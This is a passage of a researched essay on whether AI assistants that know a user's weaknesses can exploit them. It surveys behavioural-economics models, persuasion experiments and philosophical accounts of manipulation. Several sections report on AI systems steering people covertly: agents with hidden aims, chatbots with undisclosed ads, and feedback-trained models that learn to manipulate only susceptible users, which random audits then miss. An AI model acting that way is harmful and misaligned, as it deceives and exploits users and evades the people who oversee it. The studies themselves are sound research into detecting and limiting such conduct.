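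The model assumes only that the firm and the customer disagree about the customer's future tastes. Eliaz and Spiegler argue that the firm is often right, because it has an "army of marketing experts" who know how tastes tend to change. They add that a customer may not learn from the offers she gets because she doesn't realise that the firm knows more than she does, or because she thinks its knowledge applies to other people but not to her. The bias blind spot makes the second explanation quite plausible.

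A firm can design a menu for any weakness it expects some of its customers to have, which limits what an AI assistant would gain from knowing its user personally. Personal knowledge matters more for unusual weaknesses. A bank would not design a savings product around Mara's habit of agreeing to things after 10 p.m. unless it had reason to suspect that she, or people like her, had that habit.

### A deposit that gets her to the gym

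Someone who knows the first gym customer's β of 0.5 can also help her. She stays at home because, on the day, the benefit is worth 8 to her and the effort counts as 10, which leaves her 2 short. Suppose the gym takes a deposit of 3 for each visit in advance and returns it when she arrives. On the day, she then weighs 8 − 10 + 3 = 1, so she goes. The deposit costs her nothing, and she gains 6 from each visit, or 60 from all ten.

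Both gyms knew the same thing about her, but one used it to take 60 from her and the other used it to help her gain 60. She doesn't need to learn about her bias to accept the deposit, because she thinks she would go anyway and so expects to get her money back.

But the deposit has to fit her real β. Suppose she is nearly right about herself, with a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.55. She expects to weigh 8.8 against 10 on the day, so a deposit of 1.5 looks like enough to get her there. In fact she will weigh 8 against 10. Even with the deposit, the total is 8 − 10 + 1.5 = −0.5, so she will stay at home and lose the money. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment contracts can harm people who choose the wrong one in this way, and presents evidence that people frequently do.

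A firm could deliberately design a contract around a customer's unseen bias. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* models loans with large penalties for delaying repayment. A borrower who misjudges her self-control even slightly chooses a loan that she expects to repay on time, then delays part of the repayment and pays the large penalty. Because she didn't expect to delay, she also underestimates the loan's cost and borrows too much. The paper suggests that banning penalties that jump suddenly, for example by requiring a simple linear structure, could leave borrowers better off.

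### Training a program to steer people

In these models, an economist writes down the bias and works out the best contract by hand. A computer can instead use records of people's behaviour to learn how they choose, then search for ways to steer them, without anyone naming the bias. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) is an early demonstration.

The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple game from their previous choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against this network and rewarding it whenever the network behaved as they wanted. They used the network because training the adversary on people from the start would have taken far too many games. Finally, they had the adversary play against real people.

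In the main game, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face if they won a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target more often. Before each choice, it set which squares would give a reward, based on what the player had done so far.

The researchers trained the first network on data from 484 people, then tested the adversary on 157 others. Those players chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might lead one to expect. The adversary learned to place rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice. Against a simulated player who tended to alternate, it put a reward on the other square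 just after the player had left that square.

The adversary was more effective because it had learned from people. In simulations, it steered the network that imitated human players to the target 76.4 percent of the time, while an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm steered the same network there 58.1 percent of the time.

However, the adversary gained some of this control by deciding what evidence each player saw, rather than by exploiting human bias. Even a sensible player who judged the squares by the rewards she found would have come to think the target was better. The first gym customer, by contrast, had all the facts about the gym and was wrong only about herself.

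In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rarer one. This adversary reordered the shapes without any information about the individual player. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. So general knowledge about people was enough to cause a few extra mistakes.

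The third game tested whether the same method could serve opposite goals. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of money and could send some of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. Two versions of the adversary trained on the same model of human investors. One aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The other aimed for equal earnings and left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings.

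The stakes were very small, since players from Amazon Mechanical Turk earned 40 cents, plus one cent for each smiley face or unit of money in the games that paid a bonus. They had little reason to care which of two squares they clicked, so the 70 percent result doesn't mean that a program could make 70 percent of people buy a pension. The adversary also used no language, so the result doesn't show what effect the wording of a question can have.

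An adversary's control is also limited because it may push people into situations unlike those its model of them was trained on, where the model's predictions can be wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to avoid this.

Larger models can have a related problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a general model of human choice. Centaur predicted people's next choices well in tasks it had trained on, but often didn't behave like a person when it played by itself. In one game the better option changed partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. An adversary needs a model that reacts realistically to the adversary's actions, so an adversary trained against Centaur might learn tricks that work only on Centaur.

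### Later attempts at steering

The game with two squares came from a competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to test whether quantitative models of choice could steer people better than general psychological principles. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) later reported the results from 3,521 participants. The winning entry was based on a psychological principle.

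RaCaS relied on its designers' guess that people like to feel they have discovered a pattern. As long as a participant kept choosing the target, rewards arrived at regular intervals that slowly grew longer. Choosing the other option broke the pattern, which restarted only when the participant returned to the target. Participants chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, traces the idea to informal tests in which colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic.

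A hand-written rule thus did about as well as Dezfouli's trained adversary, although the two were tested on different groups of people and never directly compared. The designers' best schedule with rewards fixed in advance reached about 64 percent, so reacting to each participant's choices seems to have helped. However, the rule and the schedule also used different patterns, so the difference may have other causes.

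Being steered left participants with fewer rewards. Among those who faced the winning program, participants who chose the target between 40 and 60 percent of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin studied a setting closer to how people use AI at work. Participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI gave each participant a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact had counted. Li and Yin trained a model to predict how people would respond, then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen answers. The altered explanations still had to support the AI's recommendation.

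Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair to particular groups, and clearly succeeded on at least one measure of fairness in three of the four tasks. When they used the same kind of model to help people decide when to trust the AI, accuracy improved in three of the four. People didn't rate the altered explanations as significantly less transparent or useful than ordinary ones in either case. This is stronger evidence that people can miss such steering, because the tasks resembled real decisions. But the explanations were false, so the study doesn't show what an AI could do with the same knowledge using only true statements.

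### When the mechanism fails

The bias has to last from when the influencer learns about it until he uses it, though it doesn't have to be constant. Mara's agreeableness comes and goes every day, but her assistant could plan around it as long as it returns each night. *Rooted in Choice* describes research in which people's individual leanings towards one alternative over another stayed stable for many months, and feedback changed them only briefly. That stability would help someone exploit such leanings, but it doesn't show that self-control or late-night agreeableness is equally stable.

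The person must also be unaware of the bias or underestimate it. A customer who knows she won't go to the gym doesn't buy the membership. She doesn't need to know her exact β, because if she remembers she went twice last year, she can insist on paying by the visit.

The influencer must also want something different from what she wants. Suppose the gym charges a fee of 60 and each visit costs it 2 to provide. With the refundable deposit, she would come ten times and the gym would keep 40. Without the deposit, she would stay at home and the gym would keep all 60. A gym that wanted only profit would not offer the deposit, because it would earn 20 more by leaving her bias alone. A gym that charged per visit would earn nothing unless she came, so it would have a reason to help her come.

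An AI's hidden objective can affect a user's choices more than the psychological techniques it uses. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) had people make financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. Agents with a hidden objective shifted people's decisions, and also giving those agents psychological strategies made almost no difference. An assistant that secretly works for someone else could therefore do harm without any special knowledge of its user's weaknesses.

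Finally, this works only if nobody else tells her about her bias in time. A friend who had watched her abandon two earlier memberships could save her the 60 with one remark. Competing gyms are less likely to warn her. Eliaz and Spiegler note that DellaVigna and Malmendier's main predictions still hold under competition. In the gym example, a rival could attract her with a lower fee, but if it told her the truth about herself, she wouldn't buy a flat membership from anyone. The rival could offer her the deposit instead, but she has no reason to prefer it as long as she thinks she will go anyway.

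Mara might ask her assistant to review a gym contract before she signs. The assistant could check her calendar to see how often she went to her last gym, and warn her if she rarely went. But if it earned a commission on the membership, it would have a reason to keep quiet, even though it was the adviser best placed to notice the problem.

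## Does an AI that knows more about people influence them more?

An assistant that talks a user into an investment might succeed because it knows that user, or because it can persuade almost anyone. Researchers can separate these explanations only by varying what an AI knows about people and keeping everything else the same.

### Total persuasion and the part that personal data adds

Suppose that 50 percent of people support a policy after chatting with an AI about something unrelated. Support is 60 percent among people who hear an AI argue for the policy, and 61 percent among people who hear the same AI argue for it with a file on each of them. The AI with the file raises support by 11 percentage points, but the file adds only 1 of them. A study that left out the group who heard the AI argue without a file would find the 11-point increase but couldn't show whether the file had contributed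 to it.

Personal data helps an AI choose what to say only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy, one about cost and one about fairness. The cost argument moves half the public 10 points and the fairness argument moves them 2, while the other half responds the opposite way. An AI that picks an argument without knowing the listener moves people 6 points on average, and one that knows the listener moves them 10. But if the cost argument moves everyone 8 points and the fairness argument moves everyone 6, knowing the listener doesn't help, because the cost argument is always the better choice.

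In a long conversation, the AI can also make both arguments. If each person responds only to the better of the two, everyone moves 10 points and the AI doesn't need to know anything about them.

### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data helps AI persuade people. In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

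Participants' odds of agreeing more with the opposing side were 81.2 percent higher when they debated GPT-4 with these details than when they debated a person without them. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 21.9 percent over the same baseline, which could easily be due to chance. People with the details did slightly worse than people without them, though that could also be due to chance.

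The 81.2 percent figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the details. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the second effect. The odds are 1.812 times the baseline with the details and 1.219 times without them, so the details were associated with a rise of about 49 percent in the odds (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

Salvi and colleagues first reported this rise as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. That means a gap at least this large would appear about 4 percent of the time if the details made no difference. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced the figure to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9 percent to a rise of 127.6 percent.

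Crossing the conventional 0.05 threshold shouldn't change anyone's mind much. The evidence was already fairly weak, because GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates with the details and 150 without. The experiment is compatible with both no benefit from the details and a benefit large enough to double the odds.

The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. The information was estimated to help GPT-4 and slightly hurt the human debaters, but neither effect was statistically significant, and the correction doesn't report a test of the difference between them. Salvi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's arguments were very similar on measures such as tone and analytical language whether or not it had the information. It could still have chosen different arguments and made them in the same style.

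### Political messages fitted to the reader

Two larger studies of political persuasion found that personal data added little or nothing. In the earlier one, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote thousands of messages of about 200 words for individual readers in real time. The messages covered digital privacy, renewable energy, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Some readers got a message tailored to their own demographic and political details, some got one tailored to false details, and others got the best generic message.

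Averaged over the four issues, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points and the accurately tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could be chance. Each additional fact GPT-4 had about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

Messages tailored to false details moved opinion by 3.12 points, about half as much as the generic ones. So an AI with a wrong user model can be less persuasive than one with no user model. Accurate tailoring clearly beat false tailoring on NATO, where the two moved opinion by 5.62 and 0.96 points, but not on average across the issues.

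Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive case for a policy may depend little on who is listening. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge demographic groups or reduce them to stereotypes. If it knows only that a reader is a 60-year-old Republican woman, it may write for a typical member of that group, even if she isn't much like one. An AI with years of her messages wouldn't have to rely on the stereotype, so this second explanation leaves more room for improvement.

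Teeny and Matz warned against reading the result as proof that AI can't make personalised persuasion work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they expected future experiments to find advantages to personalisation.

The second study was much larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of using personal data:

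- They put the person's initial opinion, and her own written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model to use the same data to predict which of several candidate replies would persuade the person most, and sent her that reply.

On average, personal data increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average conversation produced. No method of using personal data added more than 1 point in any of the studies. By comparison, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than another that differed only in its later training.

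The study was large enough to distinguish a small benefit from none. It doesn't contradict the corrected debate result, which is compatible with a small benefit.

Other studies of political messages have had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. But *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. A later study from the same group, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that this advantage remained even when people were warned about the targeting.

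### An AI that beat champion debaters

An AI can be very persuasive without knowing much about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

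In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These figures measure total persuasion. The main comparisons varied who was persuading, whether the debaters had coaching, and how much the AI could write, but not what the AI knew about the other person. So the study doesn't show whether personal data would have made the AI more persuasive.

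The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster, than the human debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Opinions moved more when a persuader made more claims, and the total number of claims predicted this movement better than the number of accurate ones.

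Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone who hears more claims may also be more likely to hear the one that convinces her. If this last explanation is right, an AI that can make 37 claims has less need to know which one will work on her.

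Personal data might matter more when the AI can say very little. The GPT-4 debater had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the advertisements that worked better when matched to personality were also short. But the tailored 200-word messages had no advantage, so length can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would vary both the length of a message and the personal data behind it.

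A question to Mara about her savings would be short. Her assistant would probably mention the fund's 8 successes or its 2 failures, and wouldn't add 35 other claims.

### Richer data, softer choices and longer contact

Personal data may have added so little because the data was poor. You can learn much less about someone from her age, education and party than from a year of her messages. Researchers have partly tested this idea by giving an AI more information. Going from one demographic fact to nine made no clear difference, and giving the AI a person's own explanation of her opinion had little effect. But demographic facts may be the wrong kind of information, however many an AI has, and none of these experiments gave an AI a long private history.

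People may also hold political opinions more firmly than preferences about what to buy. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested consumer advertisements on 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. They had ChatGPT use each person's scores to write one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, then compared these with generic advertisements. They present the results as further evidence that personalised persuasion works.

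That fits the idea that purchases are easier to influence, but the advantage of personality-matched political advertisements doesn't fit it. The advertising studies also used personality scores rather than demographic facts, so the type of data might explain the difference just as well as the type of choice. To separate the two, researchers would have to use the same data on the same people to try to persuade them both to support a policy and to buy a product.

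The debate study did vary how strongly people tend to feel about a topic. GPT-4 with personal details clearly outperformed human debaters on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not on topics where they were strong. On the strong-opinion topics, its odds of persuading people were an estimated 64.2 percent higher than those of human debaters, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Because the comparison was with human debaters, it doesn't show whether the personal details were less useful on those topics.

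Length of contact may matter too. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a single message from it, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. So longer contact can increase an AI's influence even without personal data. But these conversations lasted only about nine minutes, so the finding may not hold for months of daily use.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen these effects, but the researchers leave that question to future work. They note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, while messages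 from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective.

Fading protects the user less when the AI needs only one decision. If Mara agrees at half past ten to move 20,000 euros, the assistant can transfer the money that night. She might have second thoughts in the morning, but by then she would have to undo the transfer.

### When the AI has a hidden aim

In most of these experiments, people could see that someone was trying to change their minds. An AI assistant with a hidden aim would appear to be giving advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues found that a hidden aim was enough to shift people towards harmful options. But they compared agents with different objectives and tactics, so their study doesn't measure how much knowing more about their users would have increased the agents' influence.

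*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) came closer to measuring this. In the experiment, 1,035 people each chose an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o. If someone asked whether to start investing, for example, the AI might secretly try to convince her that investing more money is generally a good idea, even when the risk is high. Other participants talked to an AI with a hidden aim meant to benefit them, or to one with no hidden aim.

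In three of the six experimental groups, GPT-4o received a detailed profile of the person, covering their age, income, work, relationship status, hobbies, personality scores, moral values and life goals. This was much more than the GPT-4 debater had. But participants had supplied all of it themselves in a questionnaire, so it was unlikely to include many of their blind spots.

Giving the AI a harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would shift towards the harmful belief. Some groups with the same aim differed only in whether the AI used the profile, so comparing them could have shown whether the profile made the AI more influential. But the paper doesn't report whether beliefs changed more in the personalised conversations than in the generic ones.

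It does report whether the profile helped models predict how much a person's belief would change. The models read the conversation and the person's initial rating, then estimated the final one. The correlation between GPT-4o's predicted changes and the actual changes was 0.460 without the profile and 0.453 with it. Of the four models tested, only DeepSeek improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. A model that can't use a profile to predict how someone will respond will probably struggle to use it to choose the right approach.

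The design also limited how well GPT-4o could exploit a participant's profile. Before each reply, the program randomly drew three tactics, such as guilt, flattery or framing something as a loss, and GPT-4o could use one of them or none. If the profile suggested that a participant was prone to guilt, GPT-4o could appeal to her guilt only when that was one of the three tactics drawn. An AI free to choose any tactic might have used the same profile to influence her more.

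A more ordinary reason to influence people is commercial. Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers, as they describe in The Media Online. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for instance, it might recommend a particular calorie-counting app. The researchers asked 179 people to complete everyday tasks with a chatbot that had no advertisements, undisclosed advertisements or labelled ones.

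This chatbot picked products based on the conversation itself. Many participants said it had influenced their decisions, and some said they had left those decisions entirely to it. The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful.

These are people's own accounts of how the chatbot influenced them, and people are often wrong about this. None of the three chatbots showed advertisements unrelated to the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether matching advertisements to the user made a difference. Someone who wants a diet plan has a reason to consider a calorie app whoever recommends it, so the main problem in that case is the hidden payment.

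### Learning to pick out susceptible users

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI what to aim for or which data to use. A model might also learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2025 paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, studied how this can happen when developers train a model to earn good ratings from its users.

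A hypothetical example shows why such training can favour targeting. Two of 100 users are susceptible to manipulation. All 100 rate an honest answer 6 points. The 2 susceptible users rate a manipulative answer 9, and the other 98 see through it and rate it 2.

- If the model is honest with everyone, it earns 100 × 6 = 600 points.
- If it manipulates everyone, it earns 2 × 9 + 98 × 2 = 214 points.
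- If it manipulates only the 2 susceptible users, it earns 2 × 9 + 98 × 6 = 606 points.

A model that can't tell its users apart scores highest by being honest with all of them, because manipulation would lose it points. Once it can identify the few people on whom manipulation works, it scores higher by manipulating them.

Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings meant to resemble practical chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when this brought better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

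Such behaviour is hard to catch by checking conversations at random. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 users will include none of them about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The researchers tried adding safety training and using another AI to filter out bad answers during training, which helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

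The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Simulated people can respond to messages much more strongly than real people do, and if they reward manipulation too readily, a model would learn it too easily. The study shows that training on feedback can produce targeting, but it doesn't measure how often commercial assistants target users.

Hackenburg and colleagues used records of how real people's opinions had changed to train a model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person. Personal data still added less than a point to the persuasive effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model could only choose between replies that another model had already written. It also aimed to change political opinions, while an assistant trained on ratings could use flattery to get higher ratings.

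In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 more recent models in 1,000 scenarios. They gave each assistant an objective that the simulated user couldn't see, and gave each simulated user a personality and psychological weaknesses. An AI judge scored each conversation on 15 manipulative strategies, and four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable as those four, which suggests that more capable models don't have to be more manipulative.

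However, GPT-4o played the users and was also the judge, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how real people would respond. Its main results compare models, scenarios and strategies, but they don't show whether a model treats a susceptible user differently from a more resistant one, which is what made the earlier result worrying.

### What an average gain can hide

Most of these experiments report an average over everyone who took part. An average gain of 0.4 points could mean that personal data makes an AI slightly more persuasive with everybody, or that it adds 20 points for 2 percent of people and nothing for the rest. Neither result might matter much for public opinion, but the difference matters a great deal for exploitation, because in the second case a few people would be very vulnerable.

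Today's AI systems can persuade people effectively with little personal data, and a hidden aim can make their advice harmful. In political conversations, giving the AI a short profile of the user has made only a small difference on average. The claim that an assistant with years of someone's messages would influence her much more is an extrapolation. The best argument for it is that these experiments mostly used personal data to choose arguments, and never to wait for a moment when the person was easier to influence. The best argument against it is that more facts about a person have so far added little, even to a model's ability to predict how that person's beliefs will change.

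An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could give the same assistant a user's own long record, another user's record or no record, and have it recommend the same modest purchase. Comparing the user's own record with no record would show how much the knowledge added overall, and comparing it with another user's record would show how much depended on the record being about that user. The researchers would also have to let the assistant choose when to recommend the purchase, because an assistant with Mara's record could ignore almost everything in it and wait until after 10 p.m.

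## Does exploitation mean something different when only one side sees the weakness?

Mara agrees to almost anything after 10 p.m. Her assistant knows this, but she doesn't. If it asks her at 10:30 to move her savings, one could object that it took advantage of her, as a pushy salesman would if he happened to call that late. One could also object that it used a fact about her that she had no chance of knowing. Only the second objection is a reason to revise the vulnerability-exploitation account.

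### The case for leaving the account alone

The simplest view is that knowledge is only a means of exploitation and doesn't change what exploitation is. A burglar with the floor plan of a house will probably steal more than one without it, but both commit burglary. Similarly, a manipulator with a detailed user model may succeed more often than one who relies on general tricks, but he does the same wrong to each person he manipulates.

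Suppose a standard sales trick works on 5 people in every 100, and a version fitted to each person's weaknesses works on 40. The fitted version manipulates eight times as many people. That is a strong reason to fear it, but it doesn't show that any of the 40 suffered a different kind of wrong than the 5 did.

Susser and colleagues treat targeting this way, as "an exacerbating condition" rather than part of what makes an influence manipulative. They worry about platforms finding weaknesses "that individuals themselves cannot see", but they don't change their definition of manipulation to account for these.

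The asymmetry also predates AI. Friends often judge a person's intellect more accurately than the person does, and a man who brings up his partner's guilt in an argument may understand its effect better than she does. Philosophers haven't needed a separate concept of manipulation for such cases.

### What a smoker can guess and Mara can't

The best argument that the meaning changes comes from Susser and colleagues' reply to Sunstein. They say cigarette warnings are open because the average smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there and how it works. By this standard, an influence is open only if the person has a fair idea of why someone is trying to influence her and how.

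The assistant can easily tell Mara its aim without making its influence open. Suppose it asks her at half past ten and adds that it thinks the fund is the better choice and would like her to agree. If a friend then asked her how it was trying to persuade her, she would mention the fund's record, or perhaps the assistant's friendly tone. She wouldn't mention the time, because she believes she decides the same way at night as in the morning. A smoker can feel the disgust that the picture provokes, but Mara doesn't feel agreeable at half past ten, and the fund just seems like a good idea to her.

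Susser and colleagues already accept that people can be manipulated even when they know the manipulator's aim. The manager who threatens her staff with a convincing fake gun manipulates them, although they know what she wants. But she created their false belief, while Mara was wrong about her evenings long before she had an assistant. This difference matters because Susser and colleagues' definition covers influences that keep a person from noticing them "by undermining usually reliable assumptions", and it isn't obvious that the assistant undermined any.

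The assistant misled Mara if it chose the time because she was least likely to refuse then. People normally assume that a question reaches them when it comes up, or when the person asking has a moment. Mara's assumption would usually be right, but the assistant's choice made it wrong. If the question had come at half past ten by chance, her weakness would have affected her answer just as much, but she wouldn't have been wrong about why the assistant asked then.

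Whether the assistant's influence on Mara counts as hidden depends on how much she has to know about it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks which has to stay hidden, the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence was produced. If Mara only has to guess that the assistant is somehow trying to persuade her, its influence is open. If she has to know the mechanism, nearly every framing effect is hidden from nearly everybody, including the patient whose surgeon mentions the survival rate.

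One reasonable middle position is that a guess is good enough if it would lead the person to the right defence. A smoker who guesses that the picture is meant to disgust him can look away. If Mara learns that the assistant favours the fund, she may guard against the wrong thing by checking the fund's figures more carefully, when going to bed would help her more.

On this reading, the same request can be open to one person and hidden from another. A user who knows he gets careless at night doesn't need a warning about the hour. But if an assistant uses a weakness in Mara that only it can see, it would have to tell her about the weakness as well as its aim. The definition's wording stays the same, but in her case the assistant has to disclose more before its influence counts as open.

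The argument works better for some weaknesses than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler's suggestion that a chain of events counts as manipulation if it changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Mara's late-night agreeableness probably fits this description, since she could put off big decisions until breakfast if she knew about it. Her fear of losses may not fit, because she could know that she overrates losses and still flinch when she hears about the fund's 2 failures, just as people still see an optical illusion after measuring the lines. The assistant could therefore tell her all about this weakness and still exploit it.

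Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks cases like this refute the hiddenness account. In an earlier article, *(Online) Manipulation*, he describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks she is being manipulated, although nothing is hidden from her. Susser and colleagues would have to say that the advertisers influenced her openly, with a bad reason. Zaire may not be a perfect counterexample, because someone can understand targeted advertising in general and still not know why a particular picture works on her. But if she knows that too, hiddenness can't explain what is wrong.

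### If every disposition is a lever

Suppose an assistant exploits Mara whenever it steers her through a disposition that it can see and she can't. Suppose also that it can predict her response to any sentence. It knows, though she has never noticed, that she trusts exact numbers more than round ones, reads the first line of a message more carefully than the rest, and finds good arguments more persuasive when they are short. Anything it says will trigger some disposition that it understands better than she does, so by this definition everything it says will exploit her. Saying nothing will exploit her too, because the assistant can also predict how she will respond to silence.

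If all of an assistant's speech is exploitation, the word no longer distinguishes a good assistant from a bad one. No existing system can predict people this well, and even the best simulations of individuals greatly overestimate how much a message will influence them. But the problem doesn't depend on perfect prediction, because an assistant that knew about only five of Mara's unnoticed dispositions might struggle to write a sentence that avoided them all.

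Many of the processes behind people's decisions are hidden from them but harmless. Klenk's example is judging things by whether one recognises them, which is a sensible shortcut if recognition correlates with the quality being judged. *Manipulation in politics and public policy* similarly argues that many philosophical accounts of manipulation neglect how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. A theory that treats every departure from that ideal as a weakness will count too many things as exploitation.

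A defender of the account can reply that a vulnerability must be a disposition the person would not want to guide her decisions. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, suggests something similar when he writes that manipulators disrupt the ways of choosing that people "themselves would critically endorse" on clear reflection. Susser and colleagues agree with him only in part, because they care about whether the person is aware of the influence, not whether she decides rationally.

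The reply deals with the easy cases. If the assistant mentions the fund's fees because it has learned that Mara cares about fees, it is using a disposition she is happy to base decisions on. But she wouldn't want to hand over 20,000 euros just because it was late. The reply also covers virtues that people haven't noticed in themselves. Suppose Mara is more generous than she thinks, and the assistant tells her about an appeal for flood victims, knowing that she will give. She doesn't know she has this disposition, but she would probably be pleased to learn of it.

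A rule based only on awareness would treat Mara's generosity and her late-night agreeableness alike. Eric Cave's idea of "motive manipulation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as influence that engages unconscious motives, is close to such a rule. It would cover many blind spots, but it wouldn't distinguish the ones Mara would disown from the ones she would welcome.

Mara's fear of losses is harder to classify. If someone told her she gives losses too much weight, she might agree and try to correct for it. Or she might answer that she is cautious and wants to choose that way. Nobody can say in advance that the second answer is a mistake, because people are entitled to dislike losing money.

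Other dispositions are welcome in some decisions but not others. Mara wants her love for her mother to affect where her mother lives, but she wouldn't want it used to sell her a fund through a well-timed mention of nursing-home fees. The test therefore has to be whether she would want a disposition to affect this choice in this way.

It also depends on what she would want if she knew about the disposition, and she can't say until somebody tells her. The assistant could predict her answer, but then it would be judging whether it had exploited her. An assistant with a stake in the fund could easily conclude that she would endorse her agreeableness as a sign of her trusting nature.

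Anyone who accepts the reply also has to separate exploitation from hidden influence, and the assistant might be guilty of either without the other. If you would be content to let your worry about your weight decide whether you drink, the friends who posted the calorie articles exploited no vulnerability in the narrower sense, although their influence was still hidden.

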